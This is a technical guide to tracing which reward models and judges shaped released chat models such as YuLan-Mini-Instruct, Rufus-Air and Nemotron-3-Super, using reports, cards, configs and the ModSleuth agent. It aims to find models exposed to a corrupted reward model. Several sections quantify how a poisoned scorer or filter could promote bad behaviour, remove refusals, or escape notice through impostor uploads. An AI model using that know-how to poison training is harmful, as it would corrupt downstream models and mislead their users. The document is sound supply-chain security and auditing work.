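YuLan-Mini is a 2.4B model from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China. The card for the later release, YuLan-Mini-Instruct, names the reward model Skywork/Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The YuLan-Mini technical report covers only the base model, the version before chat training, and leaves an instruct version to future work. The conference paper by Yiwen, Song and colleagues (2025) also describes a base model. Because the card's header points readers to the base-model report, an analyst who goes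 there for training details could wrongly conclude that the developers used no reward model.

The European Open Source AI Index (2025), a secondary source that rates models for openness, reports that YuLan-Mini used "the Skywork Reward model", but doesn't give a version or distinguish the base model from the chat model. An analyst relying on it could link the wrong YuLan-Mini model to Skywork, and would be left with four possible reward models from 2024.

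The card doesn't give a revision either. But the reward model's repository has had only one upload of weights, so the name is enough to identify them unless someone has rewritten the repository's history.

The developers used the Skywork model in two stages. The first was DPO on 373,000 preference pairs. About 258,000 of these came from public datasets that the card doesn't name. For the other 115,000, YuLan-Mini generated the responses. Where a prompt had a checkable answer, the developers marked correct responses as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. The Skywork model scored responses to the remaining prompts, so it labelled at most 31% of all the pairs. The share is probably lower, because the new data included maths, science and programming, where answers can often be checked.

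The second stage was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization). The developers took 10,000 difficult prompts from the DPO data. The chat model wrote four responses to each, and the Skywork reward model scored them. PPO also needs a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, which the developers initialised from the Skywork model's weights.

The card also describes how faults in the reward model affected training. Some empty responses, such as "I hope this helps," received high scores across many prompts. The developers added rules to penalise these responses, along with unfinished sentences and mixed languages. A deliberately corrupted reward model could affect training in the same way, and rules like these would penalise only behaviour that somebody had noticed.

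The rest of the chain lies in the Skywork model's own training data. The header of its card, from Skywork, lists the dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2. Liu and colleagues break down the original version by the source of its labels, and subtracting the 4,957 pairs that Skywork later removed from Magpie Ultra gives the composition of v0.2:

| Source dataset | Pairs, original | Pairs, v0.2 | Source of the labels |
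|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 7,221 | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 6,709 | People |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | 22,828 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | 29,682 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | 2,030 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 42 | 42 | ArmoRM |
| Total | 81,973 | 77,016 | |

ArmoRM labelled 54,582 of the 77,016 pairs in v0.2, or about 71%, slightly less than its share of the original. Its scores also largely determined which Magpie pairs Skywork included. Skywork kept roughly one in six of the approximately 344,000 pairs in the four Magpie datasets.

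Skywork did not fully trust those scores. ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8B Llama model above those from 70B models, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a likely bias in ArmoRM. They lowered the scores for the 8B model's dataset by 0.1 and for one of the 70B datasets by 0.05 to make the ranking match their view of the models. This corrected a visible bias between datasets but would not have corrected one that affected all of them equally.

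Although the WildGuardMix pairs have human labels, ArmoRM may also have influenced their selection in a way that a table of annotators can't show. Skywork trained an early reward model on the other datasets, including Magpie, and used its results to decide which kinds of WildGuardMix pairs to include. In the final version, the team kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier reward model had judged correctly.

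Liu and colleagues don't state which ArmoRM checkpoint labelled the Magpie data. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 is the obvious candidate, but they name it only in their benchmark results. The public datasets that supplied 258,000 of YuLan's pairs are also unnamed. If any of those pairs came from Magpie or another ArmoRM-labelled collection, ArmoRM would have a direct link to YuLan-Mini-Instruct too. On current evidence, the Skywork model has a confirmed link to YuLan-Mini-Instruct, and ArmoRM is connected only through the Skywork model.

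### How strong a link through data is

A link's strength depends on what the reward model could change. When it chooses every label, as ArmoRM did for the Magpie pairs, corrupted scores can turn any of the available responses into the preferred one. They can't add a response that nobody wrote. Suppose 1% of responses contain some bad behaviour and the dataset has five independent responses per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one such response is

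$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

so a corrupted scorer could make the bad response the chosen one in about one pair in twenty. That is a serious change, because each of those pairs would teach the chat model to favour the behaviour over an alternative.

A filter has less room to promote a behaviour. If a share $p$ of the original rows contain it and the filter keeps a share $k$ of all rows, the behaviour's share afterwards can be at most

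$$\min(1,\; p/k)$$

About 43% of the MagPie-Ultra conversations reached SmolTalk, so corrupted scores could have increased a behaviour's share of SmolTalk's MagPie-Ultra portion by a factor of 2.3 at most. If 1,000 of the original million conversations showed a bad habit, a neutral process would have put about 431 of them among SmolTalk's 1.1 million examples, and the worst possible filter would have put in all 1,000. Skywork's selection was stricter. It kept only the top 10% of Magpie pairs outside maths and coding, so corrupted scores could have increased a behaviour's share of those pairs up to tenfold.

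Filters can do more damage by removing good behaviour. Filtering removed more than half of the conversations in MagPie-Ultra, so a corrupted filter could in principle have removed every polite refusal. The remaining rows would all look normal, so an analyst who inspected only the finished dataset would probably miss the problem. Comparing it with the unfiltered version would be a better check.

Dropping a few rows matters much less. A filter that removes 2% of a dataset can raise a behaviour's share by only about 2% of its previous value, although it could still remove a rare behaviour completely. If nobody used the scores to filter, label, weight or order the rows, corrupting the scores would have had no effect. Such a dataset gives an analyst a reason to look for later use of the scores but doesn't establish a link.

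These limits apply to a fixed set of responses but not to reinforcement learning, where the chat model writes new responses as it learns. A behaviour that starts in 1% of responses can become more common with each round of training if the reward model keeps scoring it higher.

The number of steps in a chain is therefore a poor guide to its strength. ArmoRM is closer to SmolLM2-Instruct than to YuLan-Mini-Instruct, but it only helped filter 39% of SmolLM2's instruction data. In the longer chain, it supplied most of the labels that trained the Skywork model, whose scores guided YuLan's reinforcement learning. A broad bias in ArmoRM might well have affected YuLan more than SmolLM2, although nobody appears to have measured this. A useful record would include the reward model's role, the share of rows it was used on and the share it removed, with "unknown" wherever the documents don't give a figure.

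### How mixing and renaming break the trail

Developers often combine datasets before training. The datasets have different columns, so the simplest way to merge them is to keep only the columns they share, usually the conversation, which deletes the reward scores. In a mixture like SmolTalk, a reward-score column would also be blank for many rows, since most rows came from sources other than MagPie-Ultra. A missing score column in a mixture is therefore weak evidence that no reward model was involved.

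A description of a data mixture may list its parts without explaining who or what labelled them. The card for the Skywork-Critic judge models lists the Magpie series among the training data and refers readers to version 0.1 of the preference collection. Only readers who follow that reference, or already know how Magpie works, will learn that ArmoRM was involved. Because the critic models used this older version, the analyst can't assume that every model Skywork trained used the cleaned data.

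Datasets with nearly identical names can contain different data. "Magpie Ultra" in the Skywork report is argilla/magpie-ultra-v0.1, a set of about 50,000 preference pairs. "MagPie-Ultra" in the SmolLM2 report began as a million three-turn conversations. The same Llama 405B model wrote responses for both, and ArmoRM scored both, but an analyst who treated them as one dataset would wrongly conclude that SmolLM2 and Skywork had trained on the same rows.

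Other datasets have nearly identical names under different accounts. The card *Llama-3.1-8B-Magpie-Mix-RC-UltraDPO-08* lists flydust/llama3-ultrafeedback-armorm-2, which could be a copy of the princeton-nlp dataset, a new round of scoring or something else. The analyst should give it a separate entry until a comparison of the rows shows which it is. In other cases, the name doesn't show where the dataset came from. Adhikesaven and colleagues had to follow metadata across several repositories to establish that infiwebmath-3plus came from FineMath, a collection of maths web pages.

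When a mixture lacks reward scores, an analyst can often recover them by comparing its rows with scored datasets. The analyst hashes each response in the mixture, looks for the same hashes in the scored datasets, and copies the scores across where they match. Small formatting changes produce different hashes, so it helps to standardise spacing first and then search for long shared phrases.

Matching responses is safer than matching prompts. Some prompts appear in both RewardBench and Magpie Ultra, and according to Liu and colleagues, the RewardBench team suspected that the Llama model used to write Magpie Ultra may have seen them in training and reproduced them. Two datasets can therefore share thousands of prompts even if neither was copied from the other. Long identical responses are much harder to explain that way, though they may still come from an earlier dataset that both drew on. The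 analyst needs the dates and construction scripts to work out which dataset came first, and whether the reward model scored the rows before or after the chat model's developers took them.

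## Finding reward models in technical reports, training code and configs

When a reward model scores responses during reinforcement learning, it may leave no trace in any dataset, because the chat model writes those responses during the run and developers rarely publish them. The evidence is more likely to be in the developers' technical report or in the code and settings for the run. These sources can also help with the other routes, because developers sometimes name a scorer in a report but not in the dataset card.

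### Where to look in a technical report

The best place to start is the chapter on post-training, which covers everything after the model has learned to predict ordinary text. The reward model usually appears under headings such as "Preference alignment", "Reward design" or "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Scorers that ran before training appear under headings about filtering or preference data.

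Some of the best evidence is outside a report's section on RLHF. NVIDIA gives the exact name of Nemotron-3-Super's reward model in a list of released files. For Amazon's Rufus-Air, the strongest evidence is a figure caption. Appendices often contain grading prompts, which suggest that the developers used a judge model.

| Wording | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "RLHF" | A reward model scored responses during training | Which model; some developers also use the term for DPO |
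| "Verifiable rewards" or "RLVR" | Automatic checks, such as unit tests, supplied the rewards | Whether chat or safety tasks in the same stage used a model |
| "LLM-as-a-judge" | A general language model graded responses | Whether the grades affected training |
| "Rejection sampling" or "best-of-N" | A scorer picked the training responses | What did the scoring |
| "Initialized from", about a reward model | This is the reward model's parent | The name of the finished reward model |
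| "Following" an earlier project | The developers reused a method | Whether they also reused the checkpoint |

A reward model helped train a chat model if its scores fed into the training loss, set preference labels or decided which examples to keep. If the scores appear only in a results table, the developers probably used the reward model just for evaluation.

The same reward model can be used for both training and evaluation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to supply the rewards in the last stage of training. Every five steps, the team also used it to monitor progress by scoring responses to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. For the published benchmark results, the team used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

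A results table can include reward models that the developers never trained with. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) compares four reward models, but only Qwen2.5-RM-72B guided the reinforcement learning. The other three are other organisations' models, included as baselines. A keyword search would find all four. The analyst also can't assume that a team used the top scorer. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward did best on one benchmark and Athene-RM-70B on another, but the Qwen developers used neither for training. They had found that a reward model's benchmark score doesn't reliably predict how well a chat model trained with it performs.

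### Options that load a reward model

Code is often more exact than prose, because the software needs a repository name or a folder to load a model. Code was also the only evidence for nearly a quarter of the links that Adhikesaven and colleagues recovered.

TRL, OpenRLHF and verl are three widely used open frameworks for this kind of training. In their 2025 releases, these were the main options for choosing a scorer:

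| Framework | Option | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | `reward_funcs` (GRPO trainer) | A reward model, an ordinary function, or a list of either |
| TRL | `reward_model_name_or_path` (GRPO script) | A repository name or folder |
| TRL | `reward_model_path` (PPO and online DPO scripts) | A repository name or folder |
| OpenRLHF | `--reward_pretrain` | A repository name or folder |
| OpenRLHF | `--remote_rm_url` | The address of a scoring server, or a file containing a reward function |
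| verl | `reward_model.enable` | An on/off switch |
| verl | `reward_model.model.path` | A repository name or folder |
| verl | `custom_reward_function.path` | A code file, which may itself call a model |

Framework developers often rename options, so the analyst should check the documentation for the version that the run used. A requirements file usually gives the version, and so do TRL's generated model cards.

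Some teams use other software. Amazon's team adapted a framework called Slime for Rufus-Air, so a search for the options above could miss its reward model. It is safer to search for general terms and the names of popular reward models as well:

```bash
# Search the current files
grep -rniE "reward_model|reward_funcs|reward_pretrain|remote_rm|rm_path|Skywork-Reward|ArmoRM|GenRM" .

# Find commits that added or removed a name
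git log --all --oneline -S "Skywork-Reward"
```

The second command can recover a name that the developers deleted when they tidied the code, provided they published the older history.

Each match needs to be read in context. For example, the training data for Nemotron-3-Super includes problems from Skywork-OR1-RL-Data. A search for "Skywork" would find this name, but it refers to a dataset unrelated to the Skywork reward models.

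Sometimes the option doesn't give the model's name. If it holds a server address, the name should be in the script that started the server. If it holds a local folder such as `/models/rm`, the analyst can look for the command that downloaded files into that folder. Without that script or command, the code shows only that the run used a scorer.

### When a setting is only a default

A reward model's name in a config doesn't prove that the run loaded it. The standard verl settings file from 2025 included these lines:

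```yaml
reward_model:
  enable: False
  model:
    path: ~/models/FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1
```

FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 is a public reward model, but the first setting turns the reward model off. A team that trained only on maths problems with checkable answers could therefore publish a complete config that lists a reward model it had never downloaded.

verl manages its settings with a tool called Hydra, which normally saves two useful files for each run. `config.yaml` has every setting, including the defaults, while `overrides.yaml` has only those that somebody changed on the command line. If the reward model's path appears in the second file and the switch is on, somebody chose that model deliberately.

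An active default in the code may be the value that a run used. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced part of the training data for DR Tulu, a research assistant model, to a pipeline called ScholarQA. The pipeline's code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so they inferred that Claude had generated the data. That inference is reasonable, but whoever ran the pipeline could have selected another model. Likewise, a training run probably used the default reward model in its code, but confirming this requires a saved command or log.

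Example scripts are even weaker evidence. They show how someone could use the software, and a team may have copied the example and changed only the reward model.

### Saved arguments and run logs

Files that the training software writes during a run are better evidence than a general-purpose config. Hugging Face's software saves many of a run's settings in `training_args.bin`, which developers sometimes upload along with the weights. Loading this file can execute code hidden inside it, so it is safer to search it for readable text:

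```bash
strings training_args.bin | grep -i reward
```

This works for methods that store the reward model's path among the training arguments, as TRL's PPO did in 2025. It can fail for GRPO, where the script passes the reward model to the trainer separately. Then `trainer_state.json` may help, because it contains the run's logged measurements, and TRL labels each scorer's average score with the scorer's name, for example `rewards/Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B/mean`.

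The label in the log leaves out the account name, so the log would look the same if the run had loaded a corrupted copy that an attacker uploaded under another account with the same model name. The launch command should show which copy the run loaded. Public logs on Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs, often include that command, the full settings and the code's commit hash.

### Apertus: separate scorers for separate topics

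*Apertus* names the reward model used for ordinary prompts in its alignment section: "Specifically, we use Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B". The next paragraph shows that the Swiss team used the scores in training, with an offline method called QRPO.

For controversial prompts, the judge, Qwen3-32B, rated each response against the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 articles on how the model should behave. The team didn't simply take the number from 1 to 9 that the judge wrote. It calculated an average weighted by the judge's probability for each number,

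$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the answer $k$. If the judge gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score would be 7.4. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring responses in pairs to rank them.

These scores are decimals, although judge models usually produce whole numbers. An analyst could easily make the mistake of attributing every decimal score in the Apertus data to the Skywork model.

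The developers also released their post-training code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate checkpoints. The scoring took place before training, so the reward model's revision is more likely to be in the data-preparation scripts than in the post-training code.

### Rufus-Air: a reward model tied to the released weights

Amazon researchers built the chat model Rufus-Air in 2026 from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it in eight stages, ending with RLHF. The sentence that identifies the reward model is "Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B provides the reward".

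The figure caption identifies the training run that used the Skywork reward model and marks iteration 29 as the checkpoint that the team released as Rufus-Air. This shows that the reward model wasn't used only in an abandoned experiment. Most reports don't include this information.

The team used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences. Rufus-Air generated new responses to these prompts, and the Skywork model scored them. The team used the original human labels only in an analysis before training, so someone tracing the model through its datasets alone would probably conclude, wrongly, that those labels shaped it.

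The reward model's influence is visible in the results, although the team also penalised long responses. During this stage, Rufus-Air's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative-writing prompts and from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. A corrupted reward model in its place could presumably have changed open-ended responses a lot without much effect on maths or instruction-following tests.

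An earlier stage, which trained the model to follow instructions, used a judge model with a grading rubric. That stage needs its own entry in the trace.

### Nemotron-3-Super: a name spread across documents

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-3-Super with a generative reward model, or GenRM, which is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it scores responses. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an earlier version receives a conversation and two candidate responses, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. A judge model can do this from a prompt alone, but NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train the GenRM specifically for it.

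The evidence linking Nemotron 3 Super to its reward model is spread across three sources. The RLHF section of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives the GenRM's starting point, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, but not the finished model's name. NVIDIA's list of released checkpoints gives that name, Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603, and describes the model as "GenRM used for RLHF". The reward model's card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces in *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), confirms that the model started from that Qwen model and was used to train Nemotron-3-Super.

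Adhikesaven and colleagues say that the full chain takes three documents to assemble: the Nemotron paper, the GenRM's card and the card for its preference data, but not the chat model's own card. The Nemotron paper is enough to link the chat model to the GenRM, because it includes the release list. The other two documents help to trace where the GenRM came from, but part of its origin is still unknown because NVIDIA trained it partly on "more recently collected human preference data" that the paper doesn't identify.

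The phrase "used for RLHF" also understates the GenRM's role. According to the RLHF section, NVIDIA used the GenRM throughout the first reinforcement learning stage as well as in the final one. The first stage covers 21 task environments, including chat and safety, but its title includes "Verifiable Rewards", so an analyst who read only that section might assume that automatic checks supplied all the rewards.

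NVIDIA published the GenRM on March 11, 2026, the same month as Nemotron-3-Super, so it almost certainly trained the chat model with an internal copy. Later tampering with the public copy could have affected only models trained with that copy. However, the GenRM was built on a Qwen model that was already public, so a fault in the Qwen model could have carried over into the GenRM.

NVIDIA has several similar reward models. It used Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM for Nemotron 3 Nano, and FriendliAI also hosts a copy of that reward model's card. Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603 started from the same Qwen checkpoint, but the two are not interchangeable because NVIDIA trained the newer "-2603" model to apply written principles. This let the team guide the chat model's behaviour on topics such as safety and its own identity.

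The report for another NVIDIA model names only the reward model's parent. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) says that the developers "utilize Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507" as their generative reward model, trained with the HelpSteer3 method. The reward model is therefore a trained descendant of that Qwen model, not the original. It may be the same one that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano, because the team followed that model's recipe closely, but the description doesn't establish this, so the entry should give only the parent.

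A model card that a user re-uploaded to FriendliAI (2026) also describes a GenRM used in the RLHF training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger model. Because the card is a re-upload, an analyst should find NVIDIA's original card or technical report before recording the link as confirmed.

### LLM-jp-4: a judge and no trained reward model

LLM-jp-4 is a family of Japanese chat models in two sizes. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) document the scoring thoroughly in *LLM-jp-4*. They used no trained reward model and did no reinforcement learning. They trained with DPO, and the report states where the labels came from: "We used gpt-oss-120b as the judge model to score the generated responses."

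For each prompt, the chat model wrote four responses. The judge, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rated most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The team paired the highest-scoring response, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one. For helpfulness, they kept a pair only if the best score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst.

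The same judge, gpt-oss-120b, had already rated each example in the instruction data on five qualities, and the team kept only examples with the top score on all five. It had also written the reasoning and most of the final answers in that data. GPT-5.4 also appears in the paper as a judge, but it graded only finished models.

The team's data policy makes a hidden link to ArmoRM in the older datasets less likely. The policy excludes data built with models whose licences restrict later use, including Meta's Llama models, and the team checked papers, dataset cards and code for violations. ArmoRM is based on Llama 3, so a dataset filtered by it should have failed that check. However, the team could only exclude data if its developers had disclosed using such a model.

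LLM-jp-4 belongs under "another signal used" in a search for chat models exposed to a corrupted reward model. It would become relevant to that search again if the corrupted checkpoint were a copy of gpt-oss-120b.

### When the paper, card and code disagree

Many apparent conflicts between sources disappear once the analyst checks which training stage, model size and version each one covers. NVIDIA's release list, for example, appears to conflict with its RLHF section about when the GenRM ran because the list is less complete. When one source is vaguer than another, the analyst should accept the more specific claim unless something contradicts it.

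If a real conflict remains, the analyst should prefer the source closest to the run that produced the released weights:

1. Logs or saved settings from that run.
2. A statement by the developers that connects the reward model to the released checkpoint, such as the Rufus-Air caption.
3. A launch script or config from before the release whose other settings match the run.
4. A general description in the technical report or model card.
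5. Defaults, example scripts and third-party summaries.

Code doesn't automatically outrank the paper, because research repositories often contain settings from abandoned experiments and developers may change the code after release. A config ranks third only if something connects it to the run that trained the chat model.

The analyst should keep the rejected claim in the record, along with the reason for rejecting it. If two equally good sources name different checkpoints, the analyst should record only what they have in common, such as "a second-generation Skywork model", and treat the chat model as possibly exposed to either checkpoint. Similarly, Adhikesaven and colleagues' system flags conflicts for an audit, and a person examines any that remain unresolved.

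The analyst can check whether a released config belongs to the right run by comparing its other settings with the published account. The Apertus team trained with both DPO and QRPO before choosing QRPO, so a DPO config in its repository would come from that comparison rather than the final run. The final runs used a learning rate of 0.0000005 for the 8B model and 0.0000001 for the 70B model. For Rufus-Air, a config with prompts from HelpSteer3 would belong to a rejected experiment, even if it listed the right reward model.

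The number of training steps is another useful check. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model trained on 154,561 preference pairs for two passes, with 256 pairs per step:

$$\frac{154{,}561 \times 2}{256} \approx 1{,}208$$

A log that ends near step 1,208 fits that run, and one that ends near step 1,126 fits the larger model, which was trained on 144,131 pairs. A log that ends at step 300 probably comes from a test or an interrupted run.

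Even the right config may point to files that have since changed. After training, the developers of Olmo 3 replaced some documents in their published training data with a "[REMOVED]" marker. NVIDIA's published reinforcement learning data for Nemotron-3-Super contains placeholder rows for problems that users have to fetch with a separate script. A reward model's owner can also replace its weights without changing its name.

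A config that clearly doesn't match the run is evidence of what the team had available. It can support a probable link when the report describes a reward model without naming it, but it can't confirm the link.

### The documented cases

In this table, "exact repository" means that the evidence identifies the repository but not necessarily the revision.

| Chat model | Reward model or judge | Route | Deciding source | Version certainty |
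|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, ordinary topics | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scores for offline training | Technical report, alignment section | Exact repository |
| Apertus, controversial topics | Qwen3-32B (judge) | Scores for offline training | Technical report, alignment section | Model name |
| Rufus-Air | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | Technical report, RLHF section and figure caption | Exact repository, tied to the released weights |
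| Nemotron-3-Super | Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603 | Reinforcement learning | Release list in the technical report; reward model's card | Exact repository |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | Reinforcement learning | Reward model's card | Exact repository |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | GenRM built on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Reinforcement learning | Technical report | Parent model only |
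| Nemotron 3 Ultra | An NVIDIA GenRM | Reinforcement learning | Re-uploaded card | Unconfirmed lead |
| LLM-jp-4 | gpt-oss-120b (judge) | Labels for DPO; filtering instruction data | Technical report | Model name |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-RM-72B | Reinforcement learning | Technical report | In-house model name |
| SmolLM2-Instruct (1.7B) | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Filtering instruction data | Data-processing code | Exact repository |
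| YuLan-Mini-Instruct | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Labels for DPO; reinforcement learning | Chat model's card | Exact repository, with only one upload of weights |

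## Tracing with AI agents, and checking the result

To test ModSleuth, Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to draw up complete dependency graphs by hand. They gave up after many hours on a single model left them with nothing close to an exhaustive graph. An AI agent, a language model that can search, open files and run commands by itself, can read far more documents than a person can in the same time. It can also misread them, so someone has to check the links it returns.

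### How ModSleuth builds a trace

ModSleuth uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and divides the work into six steps.

1. The agent gathers the official sources for a release: technical reports, model and dataset cards, code, release blogs and the pages they link to. It ignores third-party pages and sorts the rest into batches by topic.
2. It records every mention of a model or dataset exactly as the source spells it, along with the passage. At this point "GenRM" in one document and "Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603" in another are still separate entries.
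3. It resolves the names, placing each mention in the identity lattice. For anything on Hugging Face, a metadata lookup confirms that the repository exists and follows its recorded parents and subsets. ModSleuth flags clashing names and nonexistent repositories before it builds any links.
4. It rereads each batch with the resolved names to hand and builds links. A link holds the two models or datasets, a free-text description of the role, a coarse type and the supporting passages. ModSleuth rejects any link that has no evidence or an unresolved name.
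5. It merges claims about the same relationship and keeps the most specific name. Where sources conflict, it sends the link to the audit described earlier.
6. It repeats the process upstream, treating each newly found model or dataset as the next target.

Keeping steps 2 and 3 apart helps with families of similar reward models. If the agent decided on first reading that "GenRM" meant the one used for Nemotron 3 Nano, it could file all the later evidence under the wrong checkpoint.

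Users can choose the search method for step 6. A breadth-first search gives the widest coverage, a depth-first search follows one chain to its end, and a beam search expands only the most central ancestors at each level. Depth-first search suits a reward-model trace. For Nemotron-3-Super, it would lead from the chat model to the GenRM, then from the GenRM's card to two of its preference data sources, HelpSteer3 and parts of arena-human-preference-140k.

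ModSleuth traces upstream from a chat model. An analyst who starts with a corrupted reward model needs to trace downstream, so they would have to run ModSleuth on every plausible chat model and then search the combined graph for the reward model's name.

### How many links it found

Adhikesaven and colleagues tested ModSleuth on Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3, a small multilingual model from Hugging Face. They gave four general-purpose systems the same task in a single prompt, with instructions to keep tracing upstream. The table counts only links that passed a separate verification step.

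| Release | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Code, single prompt | ChatGPT Deep Research | ModSleuth, target's own links only | ModSleuth, including links further upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 59 | 87 | 91 | 37 | 182 | 305 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 156 | 75 | 78 | 70 | 237 | 613 |
| DR Tulu | 46 | 44 | 37 | 28 | 42 | 44 |
| SmolLM3 | 53 | 77 | 69 | 36 | 23 | 98 |
| Total | 314 | 283 | 275 | 171 | 484 | 1,060 |

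The last column is the fairest comparison, because the other systems could also report links further upstream. ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies, more than three times as many as the best single-prompt system, which found 314. Nearly all of the lead comes from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have long data pipelines. On DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46.

ModSleuth's strictest count for SmolLM3 was 23 links, below every baseline. This probably understates its performance, because the strict count includes only links whose downstream end is SmolLM3 itself, under its standard name, while the baselines' totals can include links further up the chain. With those included, ModSleuth found 98, against 77 for the best baseline. Still, for a chat model with a short pipeline, a single well-written prompt may find nearly as much.

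The single-prompt run of Claude Code used the same agent as ModSleuth and found 275 links, so the staged process seems to account for much of the improvement. But the staged process also did more work, since it ran many separate extraction jobs. Adhikesaven and colleagues didn't test an expert guiding a general-purpose agent, which might have narrowed the gap. Newer models may also do better from one prompt.

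These totals depend on the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the cited pages, searched the web for corroboration and marked each link as verified, refuted or unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 separately audited the larger graph. Claude models therefore did both the extraction and the checking. Suppose developers write that a reward model "scored the responses", but they only plotted the scores. If one Claude model concludes that the scores were used in training, another may well make the same mistake. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using verifiers from other model families.

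The error rate is also unknown, because the paper doesn't report how many links the verifier refuted. The full graph has 9,112 links, of which 7,458 lie outside the four targets' dependency chains. That leaves 1,654 inside them, the same number that the paper reports as verified there. So either the team removed the refuted links before counting, or the verifier accepted every link.

The number of missed links is also unknown, because there is no complete graph to compare against. The 1,060 links found could be most of the documented dependencies or a small part of them.

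The four releases are also unusually well documented. Two of them, Olmo 3 and DR Tulu, come from the Allen Institute for AI, where two of ModSleuth's three developers hold positions, so the team presumably knew those documents well. ModSleuth found 465 upstream models and datasets for Nemotron-3-Super but only 17 for DR Tulu, which Adhikesaven and colleagues attribute partly to DR Tulu's less extensive public documentation. An agent would have much less to read for a typical chat model with an automatically generated card.

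### Which documents held the evidence

For each of the 9,112 links in the full graph, Adhikesaven and colleagues recorded which kinds of document supported it.

| Supporting documents | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face cards only | 669 | 7.3% |
| Training code or scripts only | 2,142 | 23.5% |
| Technical reports only | 2,777 | 30.5% |
| Release blogs only | 18 | 0.2% |
| Other documents only | 486 | 5.3% |
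| Several types | 3,020 | 33.1% |

An analyst who reads only cards would find at least 7.3% of these links, and only about 40% even if a card supported every link in the last row. An analyst who reads the reports and code but no cards would find between 54% and 87%. Cards are a sensible place to start because they are quick to read and often lead to the other documents, but a trace that stops there will miss most of what the developers disclosed.

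These shares might not hold for reward models. They cover every kind of dependency, and about half of the 1,654 verified links within the targets' chains connect a model to its training data. Most of the 9,112 links concern earlier versions and sibling models, not the four releases themselves. Some of the code-only links may also be minor, such as a preprocessing tool that the developers didn't consider part of the training pipeline. But the cases in the previous section are consistent with them, since the chat model's own card settled only one of the eleven entries, YuLan-Mini-Instruct's.

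Of the 1,654 verified links, only 28 (1.7%) record inherited weights, while 350 record operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it. Graphs built from Hugging Face metadata are therefore of limited use here, even Rahman and colleagues' graph, which has about fifty times as many links as ModSleuth's.

### Counting reward models in the released graph

The ModSleuth paper doesn't say how many of its links involve a reward model, and readers can't work it out from the link types because none of them is for reward scoring. The agent could have filed a reward model under `filtered_by` or `used_for_evaluation`. The second is an indirect type, so a search limited to direct dependencies would miss any reward model filed there.

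The paper's list of the most-used models doesn't answer the question either, because it counts generators, filters, rewriters and judges together. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct comes first with 70 uses, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 43. All five models on the list are general language models.

The free-text descriptions are more promising. Adhikesaven and colleagues released the code and the graphs. The paper's Hugging Face page links to the code repository and a demo but had no dataset attached in June 2026, so the repository is the place to look. With the links loaded as a list, a search might look like this (the field name is a placeholder):

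```python
import re

terms = re.compile(
    r"reward model|reward signal|GenRM|ArmoRM|PairRM|Skywork-Reward", re.I)

hits = [link for link in links if terms.search(link["description"])]
```

The analyst would then have to read every hit, because the search also returns links about the data that trained a reward model. The search would miss descriptions that use other words. Summaries can also easily omit a scorer. For example, the paper's main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the filter for SmolTalk's Magpie-Ultra branch, and only an appendix adds ArmoRM. A count made this way would therefore be a minimum, and only for the model families that ModSleuth explored. Whether the descriptions are consistent enough to give a reliable total has not been tested.

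The descriptions can also include details that an analyst would otherwise have to work out. According to one, Skywork-OR1-RL-Data makes up 5.44% of the first reinforcement learning mixture for Nemotron-3-Super. To get that figure by hand, an analyst would need to combine a config, a dataset card and a data-preparation script. A similar figure for a reward model would show how much of the training data it had scored.

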